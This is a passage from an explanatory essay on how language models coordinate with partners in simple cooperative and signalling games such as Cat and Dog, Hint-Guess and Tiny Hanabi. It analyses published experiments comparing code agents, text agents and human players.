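| less reasoning against more | it makes little difference | more reasoning helps them agree |
| "coordinate" against "differ" | they agree equally often | they agree much less when they have to differ |

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran most of these comparisons. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things in 12 categories, such as a city, a month or a positive number. Some simply had to pick a valid answer, some had to match another player, and some had to differ from one. The questions were open, so no option came first. The table gives the percentage of pairs that gave the same answer:

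| Pairs | Pick | Coordinate | Differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| different models | 36 | 52 | 8 |
| people | 14 | 31 | 4 |

In the "pick" column, different models with no reason to match agreed more often than people who were trying to, which shows how much habit contributes. But habit alone cannot explain why agreement rose under "coordinate" and fell under "differ".

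Some answers changed greatly when models had to match another model. When asked only to pick a positive number, models mostly chose 7 or 42, and only 6 per cent chose 1. When they had to match, 79 per cent chose 1. A model that only guessed what others pick when they aren't trying to match would have chosen 7. These models seem to have looked for a rule that singles out one number, as Schelling salience requires.

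The comparison with mixed pairs supports both explanations. Pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of copies, by 22 percentage points under "pick" and 20 under "coordinate". Pairs that agreed more under "pick" also tended to agree more under the other instructions, as one would expect if habits matter. But asking models to coordinate raised agreement by 16 points for different models and 14 for copies, so it helped both kinds of pair while hardly narrowing the gap between them.

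*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 models and also found that similar models cooperated more with each other. In most of its games, however, players saw each other's choices and reasoning after every round, so similar models may simply have found it easier to adapt to each other.

The evidence on longer reasoning gives less support to the view that models work out what their partners will do. Higher reasoning settings did not help GPT-oss in the experiment by Aharon and colleagues. Ten of the 16 models that Ballestero and colleagues tested were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Copies of these models agreed about 51 per cent of the time under "pick" and 70 per cent under "coordinate". For the other six models, agreement rose only from 70 to 75 per cent. The reasoning models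 improved more but still matched no more often than the others, because their answers under "pick" were more varied.

Reasoning can produce that variety. The original "coordinate" prompt asked models to think carefully, but the "pick" prompt did not. When Ballestero and colleagues added this request to "pick", agreement between copies of the same model fell from 57 to 45 per cent for the 14 models they could still test, and agreement between different models fell from 35 to 26 per cent. The original comparison therefore understates how much agreement rises when models have a reason to match. Thinking for longer seems to help only when it leads a model towards an answer its partner will also reach.

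The effect of asking models to coordinate also varied by model. Copies of DeepSeek-70B doubled their rate of agreement, from 37 to 74 per cent, but the rate for copies of Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 89 to 79 per cent. The instruction changed the models' reasoning texts more than their choices. The share of texts that discussed what others would choose, or which answer was uniquely suitable, rose by 68 percentage points, while agreement between copies rose by 14.

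The comparison between "pick" and "coordinate" cannot rule out that choosing 1 is another habit, set off by the wording of the task. Training text includes many discussions of Schelling's puzzles, so a model may have learned that 1 is the sort of answer people give in a matching game. A player who reasons about a partner should respond to facts about that partner. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they faced an identical copy, agreement between copies rose by only 1.7 percentage points. Telling them that they faced a person changed it by about 0.9 points. These small changes suggest habit, but a model told that it faced a person could switch from the answer models prefer to the one people prefer and still agree with its own copies just as often. Detecting such a switch would require comparing the model's answers with people's.

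Together, the results suggest that models coordinate mainly through habits, which give them a small set of likely answers. The instruction to coordinate often leads them to a better choice from that set. The evidence that models tailor this choice to a particular partner is weak.

### When shared habits are enough

Coordination by habit is not necessarily inferior. Suppose two copies of a model each say "heads" 60 per cent of the time when they have no reason to match. If they follow this habit, they match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If each knows that the other is a copy and which answer they both favour, they can always match by saying "heads". This also answers Gilbert's objection to salience, because Alice can predict Bob by looking at herself. Sinishaw and colleagues connect their experiment to this idea, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality.

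The argument depends on Bob being similar. Suppose he is a different model that says "tails" 60 per cent of the time. If both players answer at their usual rates, they match with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If each wrongly assumes that the other is like itself and always gives its own most frequent answer, they never match, which is worse than having no plan.

People are the clearest case of a partner whose habits differ from a model's. When Ballestero and colleagues asked for a month, 51 per cent of the models that were trying to match answered January, while the most common answer among people was November, chosen by 36 per cent. The people took part on 24 November, so the current month probably stood out to them but not to the models, which had no calendar.

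A model that correctly treats its partner as a copy may still fail to coordinate if it cannot predict its own choices, or if those choices depend on details that differ between the two players. For example, predicting the choice of a copy that always takes the first option requires knowing which option was listed first for that copy.

Shared habits are a disadvantage when the players have to differ. Copies asked to name different things still agreed 27 per cent of the time, partly because they avoided the obvious answer in the same way. When they had to name a month, for example, 30 per cent of the models' answers were September. Parikh found that models with no partner also mostly gave the same second answer when they avoided the most common one. The models did know plenty of alternatives, and agreement between copies fell to 12 per cent when Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to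 100 answers and then choose one at random. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also helped copies differ, but it made them worse at matching.

Signalling games pose a further difficulty because the players have different tasks, even when both do best by using the same reading of the signal. In Cat and Dog, Alice has to work out how she would interpret the bulb if she were Bob, and Bob has to work out how he would have used it if he were Alice, so neither player can just repeat the answer that its copy would give. Hayler and colleagues found that telling models their partner was the same model made them coordinate worse in this game.

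## Signals whose labels have one natural reading

Cat and Dog is hard because a light bulb has no particular link to a cat or a dog. In other games, the signal has an obvious meaning. For example, if Alice wants Bob to pick a certain playing card and can show him an identical one, he will almost certainly assume she means that card. Hayler and colleagues tested language models on both kinds of game, and the difference between the results indicates how much a natural reading helps.

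### How the experiments worked

The main experiments use nine small cooperative games, each built around one difficulty. Depending on the game, two players have to get past each other in a tunnel, take turns on a fragile bridge, pick the same lever, or signal, as in Cat and Dog. Hayler and colleagues added a few more games to study the effect of labels. They regard success in such simple games as necessary but not sufficient for real-world coordination.

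Five models served as code agents: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Hayler and colleagues told them to expect unknown partners and warned them in the prompt that poor coordination often comes from incompatible conventions and arbitrary ways of breaking symmetry. Any model that chose an arbitrary code did so despite this warning.

For each game in the main set, every model wrote six programs, one for each round of testing. In each round, each of the five models' programs played itself and the other four, with 100 episodes per pairing. The scores form a five-by-five table called a cross-play matrix, with self-play on the diagonal and pairs of different models elsewhere. Hayler and colleagues averaged the six matrices. They also sorted each model's six programs into three pairs to see how well those programs worked with each other.

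The 100 episodes give a precise score for a particular pair of programs, but little evidence of what the model would write next time. The sample for that question is six programs per model, or three pairs. Hayler and colleagues used the setting that makes a model's output as predictable as possible, but most leading models still vary from one attempt to the next.

Text agents cost more to test because the model has to answer at every move. Only GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast played the whole main set as text agents, each paired with a copy of itself. Text agents from different companies played together in only three games: Cat and Dog, a small version of Hanabi, and a card game called Hint-Guess.

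### Hint-Guess

*Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who wants strawberries rather than blueberries but shares no language with the shopkeeper. The customer waves a red hat to ask for strawberries, then holds up one finger to ask for one basket. People find such signals easy, and Ma and colleagues designed Hint-Guess to test whether artificial agents could learn to use them.

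Every card in the game has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Alice and Bob each hold some cards, and both can see both hands. One of Bob's cards is the target, but only Alice knows which. She shows Bob a card from her own hand, and he guesses. Both score 1 if he names a card with the target's number and letter, and 0 otherwise. Each player sees the cards in a different order, so Alice can't use a card's position as a clue.

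Two-card hands are enough to show the four cases that Ma and colleagues distinguish:

| Case | Alice's hand | Bob's hand | Target | Natural hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact match | 2B, 3C | 1A, 2B | 2B | 2B |
| similarity | 1A, 3C | 1B, 2C | 1B | 1A |
| mutual exclusivity | 1B, 3C | 1B, 2A | 2A | 3C |
| similarity and exclusivity | 1A, 3B | 1C, 2C | 2C | 3B |

With an exact match, Alice shows a copy of the target. In the similarity case she has no copy, but her 1A has the same number as Bob's 1B and nothing in common with his 2C.

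In the mutual exclusivity case, Alice's 3C has nothing in common with either of Bob's cards, but Bob can work out the target from the card she didn't show. If the target had been 1B, she would have shown her own 1B, so it must be 2A. In the combined case, Alice has no exact copy of either card, but for 1C she would have shown 1A, which has the same number. Bob can therefore take 3B to mean 2C.

An inference of this kind is called an implicature, a term from the philosopher Paul Grice. A listener draws an implicature from the speaker's choice of one signal over the alternatives, in addition to what the signal itself means. Someone who says that some of the guests have left usually implies that others are still there, since otherwise they would have said "all".

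Mutual exclusivity is the assumption that different signals stand for different things. The psychologists Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel studied it in children learning words. *Learning Language Games through Interaction* (2016) applies it to a computer that learns commands from a person. Once the computer has connected "remove red" with taking away red things, "remove cyan" probably means something else, even if the computer has never seen the word "cyan". Exclusivity doesn't require any link between the hint and the target, but Bob must know how Alice would have hinted at his other cards. If he is wrong about that, he will also be wrong about the remaining card.

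### How people and trained agents play

Ma and colleagues had ten students play with five-card hands. In one sample question, Alice holds 1C, 1B, 3B, 2C and 1A, Bob holds 1B, 2C, 2B, 2C and 2B, and the target is 2B. Alice has no 2B. If she shows 1B or 2C, Bob will think she means the identical card in his own hand. Her 3B shares a letter with both his 1B and his 2B, but she would have shown her own 1B if she meant 1B, so 3B is a good hint for 2B.

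Each student gave hints for 15 random deals and then guessed from another student's hints, without learning any of the results. They were right 75 per cent of the time on average, compared with 28 per cent for random play. The share of games in which a student's hints led to the right card ranged from less than half to more than 90 per cent. A perfect score is not possible on every deal, because Bob sometimes has more kinds of card than Alice has hints.

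With a standard neural network, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 0.85 with their training partners but 0.27, no better than chance, with agents from separate training runs. This was because each pair had made up its own code. Off-belief learning also scored 0.27, since it prevents agents from inferring anything from a signal that doesn't itself affect the score, and Other-Play reached only 0.35.

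When the network's input included the number and letter on each card that Alice could show or Bob could guess, the agents fell into two groups. Agents in one group matched similar cards, and scored 0.77 both with each other and when guessing from the students' hints. Agents in the other group used hints that had as little as possible in common with the target. They scored 0.71 with each other, but close to zero with the first group.

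The second group's code sounds perverse, but it works almost as well among players who share it, so the payoffs don't come close to ruling it out. People find one reading natural because of how they compare things, and a partner who compares them in the same way will arrive at the same reading.

### Text agents in Hint-Guess

Language models might have picked up this habit from human text. Hayler and colleagues had four text agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast) play the four cases. Each model was the hinter in 12 games per case. When the case called for an exact match, similarity or mutual exclusivity alone, all four models always gave the human-like hint and their partners always guessed right. In the combined case, they gave the human-like hint 94 per cent of the time and won 92 per cent of the games. Grok gave all three of the unusual hints, which each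 lost the game, and the other loss followed a human-like hint from Gemini.

The published description of Hint-Guess includes these cases and their intuitive answers, so the models may have seen them in training. But the models also scored about as well as the students on random five-card deals, whose answers they could not have memorised.

Hint-Guess has no safe option, so Alice loses nothing by giving the hint she finds most natural, even if she doubts that Bob will understand it. The results are good evidence that these models share a reading and mostly act on it. They don't show whether the models could tell when such a reading is reliable enough to justify giving up a guaranteed payoff.

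Even an exact match can fail. In one game Grok had the cards 1B, 3A, 1B, 3C and 2B, and it showed 1B because the target was 1B. GPT-5.4, whose hand was 3C, 3A, 1A, 1B and 1C, guessed 1A. It had noticed that Grok had only four kinds of card with which to indicate five possible targets, and had constructed a code to make the most of them:

| Card shown | Natural reading | GPT-5.4's reading |
|---|---|---|
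| 3A | 3A | 3A |
| 3C | 3C | 3C |
| 1B | 1B | 1A or 1C |
| 2B | 1A or 1C | 1B |

GPT-5.4's code does no better than the natural reading, even with a partner who shares it. With either one, Bob is certain of three targets and has to guess between the other two, so he finds four out of five on average. The code has some appeal because every hint shares at least a number or a letter with its target, while in the natural reading 2B has nothing in common with 1A or 1C and indicates them only by elimination. But to use the code, GPT-5.4 gave up the most obvious link in the game.

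### Why code agents did badly in Hint-Guess

In another failed game, Claude Sonnet showed 1C to indicate 1C. Grok removed the duplicates from both hands and sorted them. 1C was the second kind of card in Claude's hand, so Grok guessed the second kind in its own, 2A.

Text agents occasionally used such codes, while code agents relied on them. GPT-5.4 wrote a program that removes duplicates from both hands, sorts them from 1A to 3C, and matches cards by position. If Alice has too few kinds of card, the program starts again from her first one. In the exact match in the table of four cases, Alice has 2B and 3C, and Bob has 1A and 2B. The target, 2B, is second in Bob's hand, so the program shows Alice's second card, 3C. If Alice shows 2B, the program decodes it as 1A. A partner who reads the hints naturally will misread both.

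The sorting code has an advantage in self-play because it identifies the target whenever Alice has at least as many kinds of card as Bob, which the natural reading can't always do. In the game between Claude and Grok, Claude had 1B, 1C, 2A and 2C, and Grok had 1C, 2A, 2B and 3A. Claude could use exact matches for 1C and 2A. Its other cards, 1B and 2C, each share a number or letter with 2B but not with 3A, so similarity doesn't settle which of them should stand for 3A. The sorting code does settle it, so a designer who controlled both players would have good reason to prefer that code.

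The gain is small with an unfamiliar partner unless that partner sorts in the same way. Another program might keep the duplicates, sort by letter before number, or handle a shortage of hints differently, and any of these changes can alter what a card means, although GPT-5.4 described its rule as "likely to be rediscovered by another policy". Hayler and colleagues found that the code agents coordinated poorly and none of their programs successfully used mutual exclusivity or implicature.

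The form of the task may be part of the cause. A text agent looks at one deal and can notice that both players have the same card, but a code agent has to write a rule that covers every possible deal, and sorting is easy to program. The code agent also writes both halves of the program at once, which makes it easy to treat the task as designing a complete code, even though the prompt describes the partner as a stranger.

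### Two versions of Tiny Hanabi

The code agents' preference for order helped them greatly in another game. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song et al., 2018) introduced this game, now called Tiny Hanabi, which reduces Hanabi to a single signal. Alice and Bob each receive a random card, 1 or 2, and see only their own. Alice plays A, B or C. Bob sees her choice, then also plays A, B or C.

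Hayler and colleagues used the original game and a version they call Tiny Hanabi Fixed, which changes one payoff. The table shows Bob's best reply in each situation and the payoff both players then get. Any other reply to A or C gives them nothing, and any other reply to B gives them less than 8.

| Alice's card | Bob's card | Alice plays A | Alice plays B | Alice plays C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A, for 10 | B, for 8 | A, for 10 |
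| 1 | 2 | C, for 10 | B, for 8 | C, for 10 |
| 2 | 1 | C, for 10 | B, for 8 | Fixed: C, for 10. Original: always 0 |
| 2 | 2 | A, for 10 | B, for 8 | A, for 10 |

*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if both players play B, they get 8 whatever the cards, which makes B the safe option. To get 10, Bob has to reply with A if the two cards are the same and with C if they differ, so he needs to know Alice's card. She can tell him only through her choice between A and C.

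In the Fixed version, the payoffs under A and C are identical. Alice can use A for card 1 and C for card 2, or the reverse, and they earn 10 every time if Bob uses the same code. If he uses the opposite code, he always mistakes her card and they get 0. With G = 10, L = 0 and S = 8, the break-even probability is (8 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.8, which is higher than the 0.75 in Cat and Dog. Methods that ignore labels should therefore play B.

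The code agents took the risk and did well. Programs by different models averaged 9.53 when paired, and only about 3 per cent of their games ended with 0. The models had settled on A for 1 and C for 2. This code works because letters and numbers each have one familiar order, and B is already used for the safe option.

One GPT-5.2 program hedges. Its Alice always plays B, but its Bob reads A as card 1 and C as card 2 in case his partner signals. As in Cat and Dog, caution makes more sense for Alice than for Bob, who has no safe reply once he has seen A or C. GPT-5.2's self-play average of 9.67 matches five programs scoring 10 and one scoring 8.

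Text agents did worse at the Fixed version, even when paired with copies of themselves. GPT-5.2 averaged 7.88 and Grok 4.1 Fast 7.80, and both scored 0 in about one game in five. Always playing B would have scored about as well. When two programs written separately by the same model played together, they averaged 9.67 for GPT-5.2 and 10 for Grok 4.1 Fast. So these models seem able to use the code, but a text agent that has to answer once as Alice and once as Bob doesn't reliably use it in both roles.

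### When the payoffs require the opposite code

In the original game, Alice must not play C with card 2, because if Bob has card 1 they get 0 whatever he does. If she played A with both cards, Bob would not know which card she had. So the only way to get 10 every time is to play A with card 2 and C with card 1. Both players can work this out from the payoffs, and changing the names would not affect the reasoning.

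The game with a unique best code was harder for the code agents than the one with two equally good codes, though it should have been easier. The average for different models fell to 6.48, well below the safe 8, and 31 per cent of games ended with 0.

The alphabetical code now does poorly. If both players use A for 1 and C for 2, they get 10 for three of the four combinations of cards and 0 for the other, an average of 7.5. Claude Opus 4.5 found a better code that still follows the alphabet. It played A with card 1 and B with card 2, and called this "a natural, memorable convention". Alice and Bob get 10 with card 1 and take the safe 8 with card 2, so they average 9.

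GPT-5.2 followed the payoffs instead. Suppose Claude's program plays Alice and GPT-5.2's plays Bob. When Alice has card 1, she plays A, which Bob takes to mean card 2, and they get 0. When she has card 2, she plays B, Bob answers with B, and they get 8. The average is 4, although each program gets at least 9 when paired with itself.

The models contributed unequally to the low average. Every program by Grok and Gemini scored 10 in self-play, which is possible only with the code that the payoffs require, so these programs must also score 10 with each other. Claude's programs averaged 6.03 with other models' programs, and DeepSeek's averaged 4.41. Claude's programs averaged only 2.64 with each other. DeepSeek's programs averaged only 8.42 in self-play, so some of them had probably missed the best code rather than weighed it against an alphabetical one.

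Even a single designer can have trouble finding the best code by trial and error. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, compared learning methods on six games of this kind. Of five methods in which the players learn separately or with limited help from each other, three solved four games, one solved three and one solved a single game. A method that plans for both players using what they both know solved all six. All of these methods produced both players together, so they didn't have to deal with strangers.

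Language models can avoid some of this difficulty by reasoning from the rules. Hayler and colleagues also tested a game in which Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline, and he doesn't know which. Alice, standing above, can see which it is and may jump before he decides. She gains from jumping only if it is a trampoline and Bob pulls the lever, and even then she gains little. Bob can therefore infer from her jump that the lever will release a trampoline. If Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and common learning methods usually get stuck in this pattern. Programs written by several language models found the better plan.

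Like a hint in Hint-Guess, the jump is informative because Alice would have acted differently in the other case. The payoffs determine its meaning, and the words "tiger" and "trampoline" suggest the same meaning. That agreement may explain why the models did better here than in the original Tiny Hanabi, although the decision is also simpler.

### The red arrow and the extra one per cent

In two other games, labels and payoffs favor different choices. In the Semantic Selection game, both players choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. One lever pays 1.01, and another pays 1 but is described as having a big red arrow. The players match if they both follow the payoffs or both follow the arrow.

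Suppose a share q of players follow the payoffs and the rest follow the arrow. Two players drawn at random both follow the payoffs with probability q², and both follow the arrow with probability (1 − q)². Their average score is

1.01q² + (1 − q)².

| Share who follow the payoffs | Average score |
|---|---|
| all | 1.01 |
| 90 per cent | 0.83 |
| 80 per cent | 0.69 |
| half | 0.50 |
| none | 1 |

If players split evenly between the two levers, they lose about half the possible reward, even though the levers' rewards differ by only 1 per cent. When nine out of ten choose the same lever, the loss from mismatches is still about 18 times that difference.

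The Semantic Convention game is a signalling version of the same conflict. One of four numbered columns, chosen at random, is active, and only Alice knows which. She chooses a row from A to D, Bob sees it and chooses a column, and they score only if Bob has chosen the active column. Their payoff then depends on Alice's row. For each column, one row pays 1, another pays 1.01 and the other two pay nothing:

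| Active column | Row that pays 1 | Row that pays 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | C | A |
| 4 | D | C |

Matching the letters to the numbers in order (A for 1, B for 2, and so on) always gives a payoff of 1. Choosing the highest payoff in each column always gives 1.01. No letter means the same number in both codes. If column 1 is active and Alice follows the payoffs, she chooses B. If Bob follows the alphabet, he takes B to mean column 2, and they get nothing. The formula for the levers therefore applies here too.

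Code agents scored poorly in cross-play in both games. Only Gemini 3 Pro reliably followed the payoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs of the lever game and the alphabetical code in three of six runs of the other game. The remaining models switched between the two rules.

A single model that differs from the rest can lower the average considerably. If Claude always chose the arrow and the other four models always chose the higher payoff, four of the ten pairings would fail and the average would be 0.61. The actual disagreement was more widespread because some models were also inconsistent in their own choices.

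### Whether either choice is a mistake

Following the arrow is a mistake in zero-shot coordination as Hu and colleagues defined it, because their players share no labels and an arrow that only one player can see doesn't help them coordinate. Every player can find the higher payoff, since it is part of the game itself.

Models that have read the same description can both see the arrow, so this argument doesn't settle what they should choose. Suppose Bob follows the payoffs with probability p and otherwise follows the arrow. Alice should follow the payoffs if 1.01p > 1 − p, which means p is above 1/2.01, or about 0.4975. The extra 1 per cent hardly affects her decision. If 60 per cent of her likely partners would choose the arrow, she should too, and Claude's choice would then be right.

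However, a player who is unsure whether her partner's description mentions the arrow has more reason to choose by payoff. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob's description mentions the arrow. She also thinks that half of the players who see the arrow follow it, and that all other players choose the lever that pays more. She then expects Bob to follow the arrow with probability 0.4 and to choose the higher-paying lever with probability 0.6. A player who can't tell which rule is more popular therefore has some reason to prefer the one that more players are able to follow.

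The answer is less clear with a human partner, because people sometimes choose an option with a fitting label even when it has a lower payoff. Hayler and colleagues did not test people on these games, so nobody knows which lever most people would choose.

Switching between the rules is easier to criticise. With copies of itself, a model scores 1 if it always follows the arrow and 1.01 if it always follows the payoffs. A model that follows each rule half the time scores about 0.5 and is hard for others to predict. If Claude's other three programs in the Semantic Convention game followed the payoffs, two of its six programs drawn at random would use the same code only 40 per cent of the time.

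In the original Tiny Hanabi, the case for following the payoffs is stronger because more is at stake. Two players who both use A for 1 and C for 2 do worse than if they had never signalled, and even Claude's improved code scores a tenth below the best possible. But Alice still has to predict which code Bob will use, and a partner who follows alphabetical order will misread the better code. Neither game tells the players whether to put payoffs or labels first, so they must already share that order of priority.

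## Signals whose labels have several plausible readings

Tiny Hanabi Fixed and Cat and Dog have almost the same structure. In both games, Alice can signal with either of two equally good codes or take a safe option. When programs written by different models played together, they averaged 9.53 in Tiny Hanabi Fixed but −0.51 in Cat and Dog, where the safe option of removing the wall gives 5. The labels probably explain much of the difference. A and C have one familiar order, as do 1 and 2. "On" and "off" do not, and a lit bulb has no established link with either animal.

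Hayler and colleagues give the scores for each model's programs in Cat and Dog:

| Model | Program with itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
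| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

The average score of −0.51 is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the score of players who each choose a reading by tossing a coin, so a shared description gave these programs no measurable benefit.

The middle column averages the scores of three pairs of programs per model. A pair scores 10 if the two programs' readings match and −10 if they are opposite, so Grok's 3.33 means two matches and one mismatch, and DeepSeek's −3.33 means one match and two mismatches. Claude's figures imply that one of its six programs removed the wall as Alice but guessed from the light as Bob, and that the two programs in each of its three pairs had opposite readings.

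GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistent with themselves and did worst with other models, most likely because each had settled on one reading and the two readings were opposite. Claude's programs were evenly split between the two readings, so they would average about 0 with either model, and Grok's and DeepSeek's programs were mixed too. GPT-5.2's and Gemini's averages fell below 0, which probably would not have happened if the two had agreed.

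### Rival orderings

Many programs matched the light's two states with the two animals in order, first with first and second with second. This works only if both players put each pair in the same order, and the description of the game supports more than one:

- "On" comes before "off" in the usual phrase and in the rules, which mention turning the bulb on before leaving it off.
- "Off" comes before "on" in binary, where off is 0 and on is 1, and also in the alphabet.
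- "Cat" comes before "dog" in the alphabet and in the rules.
- "Dog" comes before "cat" in the list of Bob's possible moves, at least in the sample game that Hayler and colleagues print.

The resulting reading depends on both choices:

| | Cat, then dog | Dog, then cat |
|---|---|---|
| On, then off | on means cat | on means dog |
| Off, then on | on means dog | on means cat |

Two players who order the animals the same way but the light differently will always misread each other, while two who order both differently will understand each other by accident.

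The programs that Hayler and colleagues call lexicographical put "on" before "off", although "off" comes first alphabetically. A partner who sorted both pairs alphabetically would misread them. Even two developers who had agreed on "alphabetical order" could produce opposite codes if one of them applied it loosely.

Translation into German reverses the alphabetical order of the animals, as Hayler and colleagues point out, but the reading changes only if exactly one of the two orders is reversed. If both are, the first state of the light still goes with the same animal as before. German has two common words for "on", *an* and *ein*, and they fall on different sides of *aus* ("off") in the alphabet. The outcome therefore depends on the translator's choice of words:

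| Order of the light's states | Order of the animals | "On" in English | "On" in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| as in the rules | as in the rules | cat | cat |
| as in the rules | alphabetical | cat | dog |
| binary | alphabetical | dog | cat |
| alphabetical, with *an* and *aus* | alphabetical | dog | dog |
| alphabetical, with *ein* and *aus* | alphabetical | dog | cat |

The table assumes a literal translation that keeps the order of the rules. A reversal is harmful only if one player reads the English description and the other reads the German one. Two players who both read the German description and use the same rule will still agree.

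### Two readings that both seemed natural

Text agents relied less on sorting, but they also disagreed. In the first round of tests, Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so it coordinated with itself. Text agents overall, however, scored well below 5 with other models.

In the game where Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 read the light in opposite ways, Gemini played Alice. It wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", which made the bulb risky, before it settled on "on" for cat. It noted that the wall was very safe, with a guaranteed 5, and concluded that it could not be sure of the bulb. It still turned the light on, arguing that another AI, or any rational player, would probably try for the 10. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, recognised the light as a deliberate signal, but it called "on" for dog the natural convention and guessed dog. The two models lost 10 instead of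 gaining 5.

Alice's break-even probability in this game is 0.75, so Gemini needed to think that at least three in four partners would connect "on" with cat. Its opening remark suggests a probability closer to one half, and at one half the bulb is worth 0 on average. The later argument about rational players doesn't justify a higher probability. It shows that a partner who wants the 10 will guess instead of stopping, but not which animal he will guess.

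Bob's decision is easier because he can no longer get the 5. His only alternative to guessing is to stop for 0.5, so his break-even probability is just 0.525. Alice's mistake in using the bulb doesn't make stopping more attractive.

Bob may also learn something from Alice's choice. A careful Alice would give up the wall only if she thought the reading was obvious, so Bob has some reason to trust the reading that seems obvious to him, provided he thinks she sees the game as he does. This evidence is weak, though, because Gemini signalled while admitting that it couldn't be sure. Hayler and colleagues criticise GPT-5.2 for not considering stopping, which they treat as the best reply to a light. They are right if Bob has no idea what the light means, but slightly better than even odds of being correct are enough to justify a guess. GPT-5.2's decision to guess was therefore defensible, though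 its choice of dog was a mistake if most Alices mean cat by a lit bulb.

In a later test, Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 with one another. The pairings of different models averaged 2.9. Unlike its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice. Without those games, the average was 2.2. Each pairing played only five games in each arrangement of roles, which is too few to rank the models.

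Similar misunderstandings occurred in a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted that two of GPT-5.2's cards were 1s. One was a playable red 1, and the other was a useless duplicate of a yellow 1 already on the table. Gemini was pointing to the red card, which no earlier hint had touched. GPT-5.2 followed a convention common among human players, that partners give hints only about playable cards. It played the older card, the yellow duplicate, and lost the game with a score of 0. The two models used "1" in the same sense but differed on how a player should respond to the hint.

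### A light that is always on

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they don't read a signal in opposite ways. Hayler and colleagues gave each text agent the same situation 100 times and counted its moves. When Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking played Alice, they turned on the light whether they saw a cat or a dog. GPT models often did the same, and otherwise removed the wall.

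Such a light carries no information. Suppose Alice turns it on with probability a when there is a cat and b when there is a dog. Since the animals are equally likely, the chance of a cat when Bob sees the light on is

a / (a + b).

Whenever a equals b, such as when both are 1, this is one half, which is what Bob believed before. Hu and colleagues use this fact in off-belief learning, which can train Bob to draw no conclusion from the light. That is correct if Alice always turns it on.

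Bob needs only a small difference between a and b. If Alice turns the light on for every cat and for 90 per cent of dogs, the chance of a cat when the light is on is 1/1.9, or about 0.526, which is just enough to make guessing cat worthwhile.

A dark bulb is more informative than a lit one when some partners always turn the bulb on. Suppose that 60 of 100 Alices always turn it on, and the other 40 use it according to a reading that Bob shares with probability 0.6. Those 40 produce 20 lit bulbs and 20 dark ones on average, so 80 bulbs are lit in total. If Bob sees a lit bulb and follows his own reading, he is right in 30 of the 60 cases from the first group and 12 of the 20 from the second. That is a probability of 0.525, so guessing gains him nothing over stopping. A dark bulb can come only from an Alice with a reading, so he is right with probability 0.6 and should guess. Ministral, playing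 Bob, tended to do the reverse, stopping when the bulb was dark and usually guessing dog when it was lit.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking did have a reading as Bob, guessing cat when the light was on and dog when it was off. But it didn't follow this reading as Alice, so it would misread its own signal whenever there was a dog. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 with a copy of itself and failed in 53 per cent of games, about as expected if the light were uninformative. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 with a copy, mainly because it usually removed the wall.

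Text agents may fall into this pattern because they answer one situation at a time. A model that sees a cat can decide that a lit bulb would indicate the cat, and a model that sees a dog can decide that a lit bulb would warn of the dog. Each answer seems sensible alone, but if Alice lights the bulb for both animals, Bob cannot tell which one she saw. A code agent is less likely to make this mistake because it must write Alice's moves for both animals in one program. Hayler and colleagues did not test this explanation.

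Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall as Alice, and stopped as Bob when they saw only a light. They are much weaker than Qwen3-Max-Thinking at mathematics and programming. Their caution seems to depend on working through the game in writing, since they chose much worse moves when Hayler and colleagues turned off their reasoning.

### Changing only the description

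Hayler and colleagues next changed the wording but kept the payoffs the same. In one version, Alice chose between a red light and a blue light instead of between on and off. In another, the whole description was in German.

When the lights were red and blue, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also ended the game at once more often, for a payoff of 1, especially in German. Grok, Ministral and GPT-5 mini sent uninformative signals in both versions.

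Hayler and colleagues argue that a description should not affect behaviour if the underlying game stays the same, so they conclude that irrelevant wording influences the models. That follows for players who share no labels, but Alice and Bob both read the description. If the words change how likely Bob is to share Alice's reading, they should also change what she does. Turning a light on is an action and leaving it off is not, so a player might think that "on" points to something in particular. Red and blue lack that difference, so GPT's greater caution with them could be reasonable.

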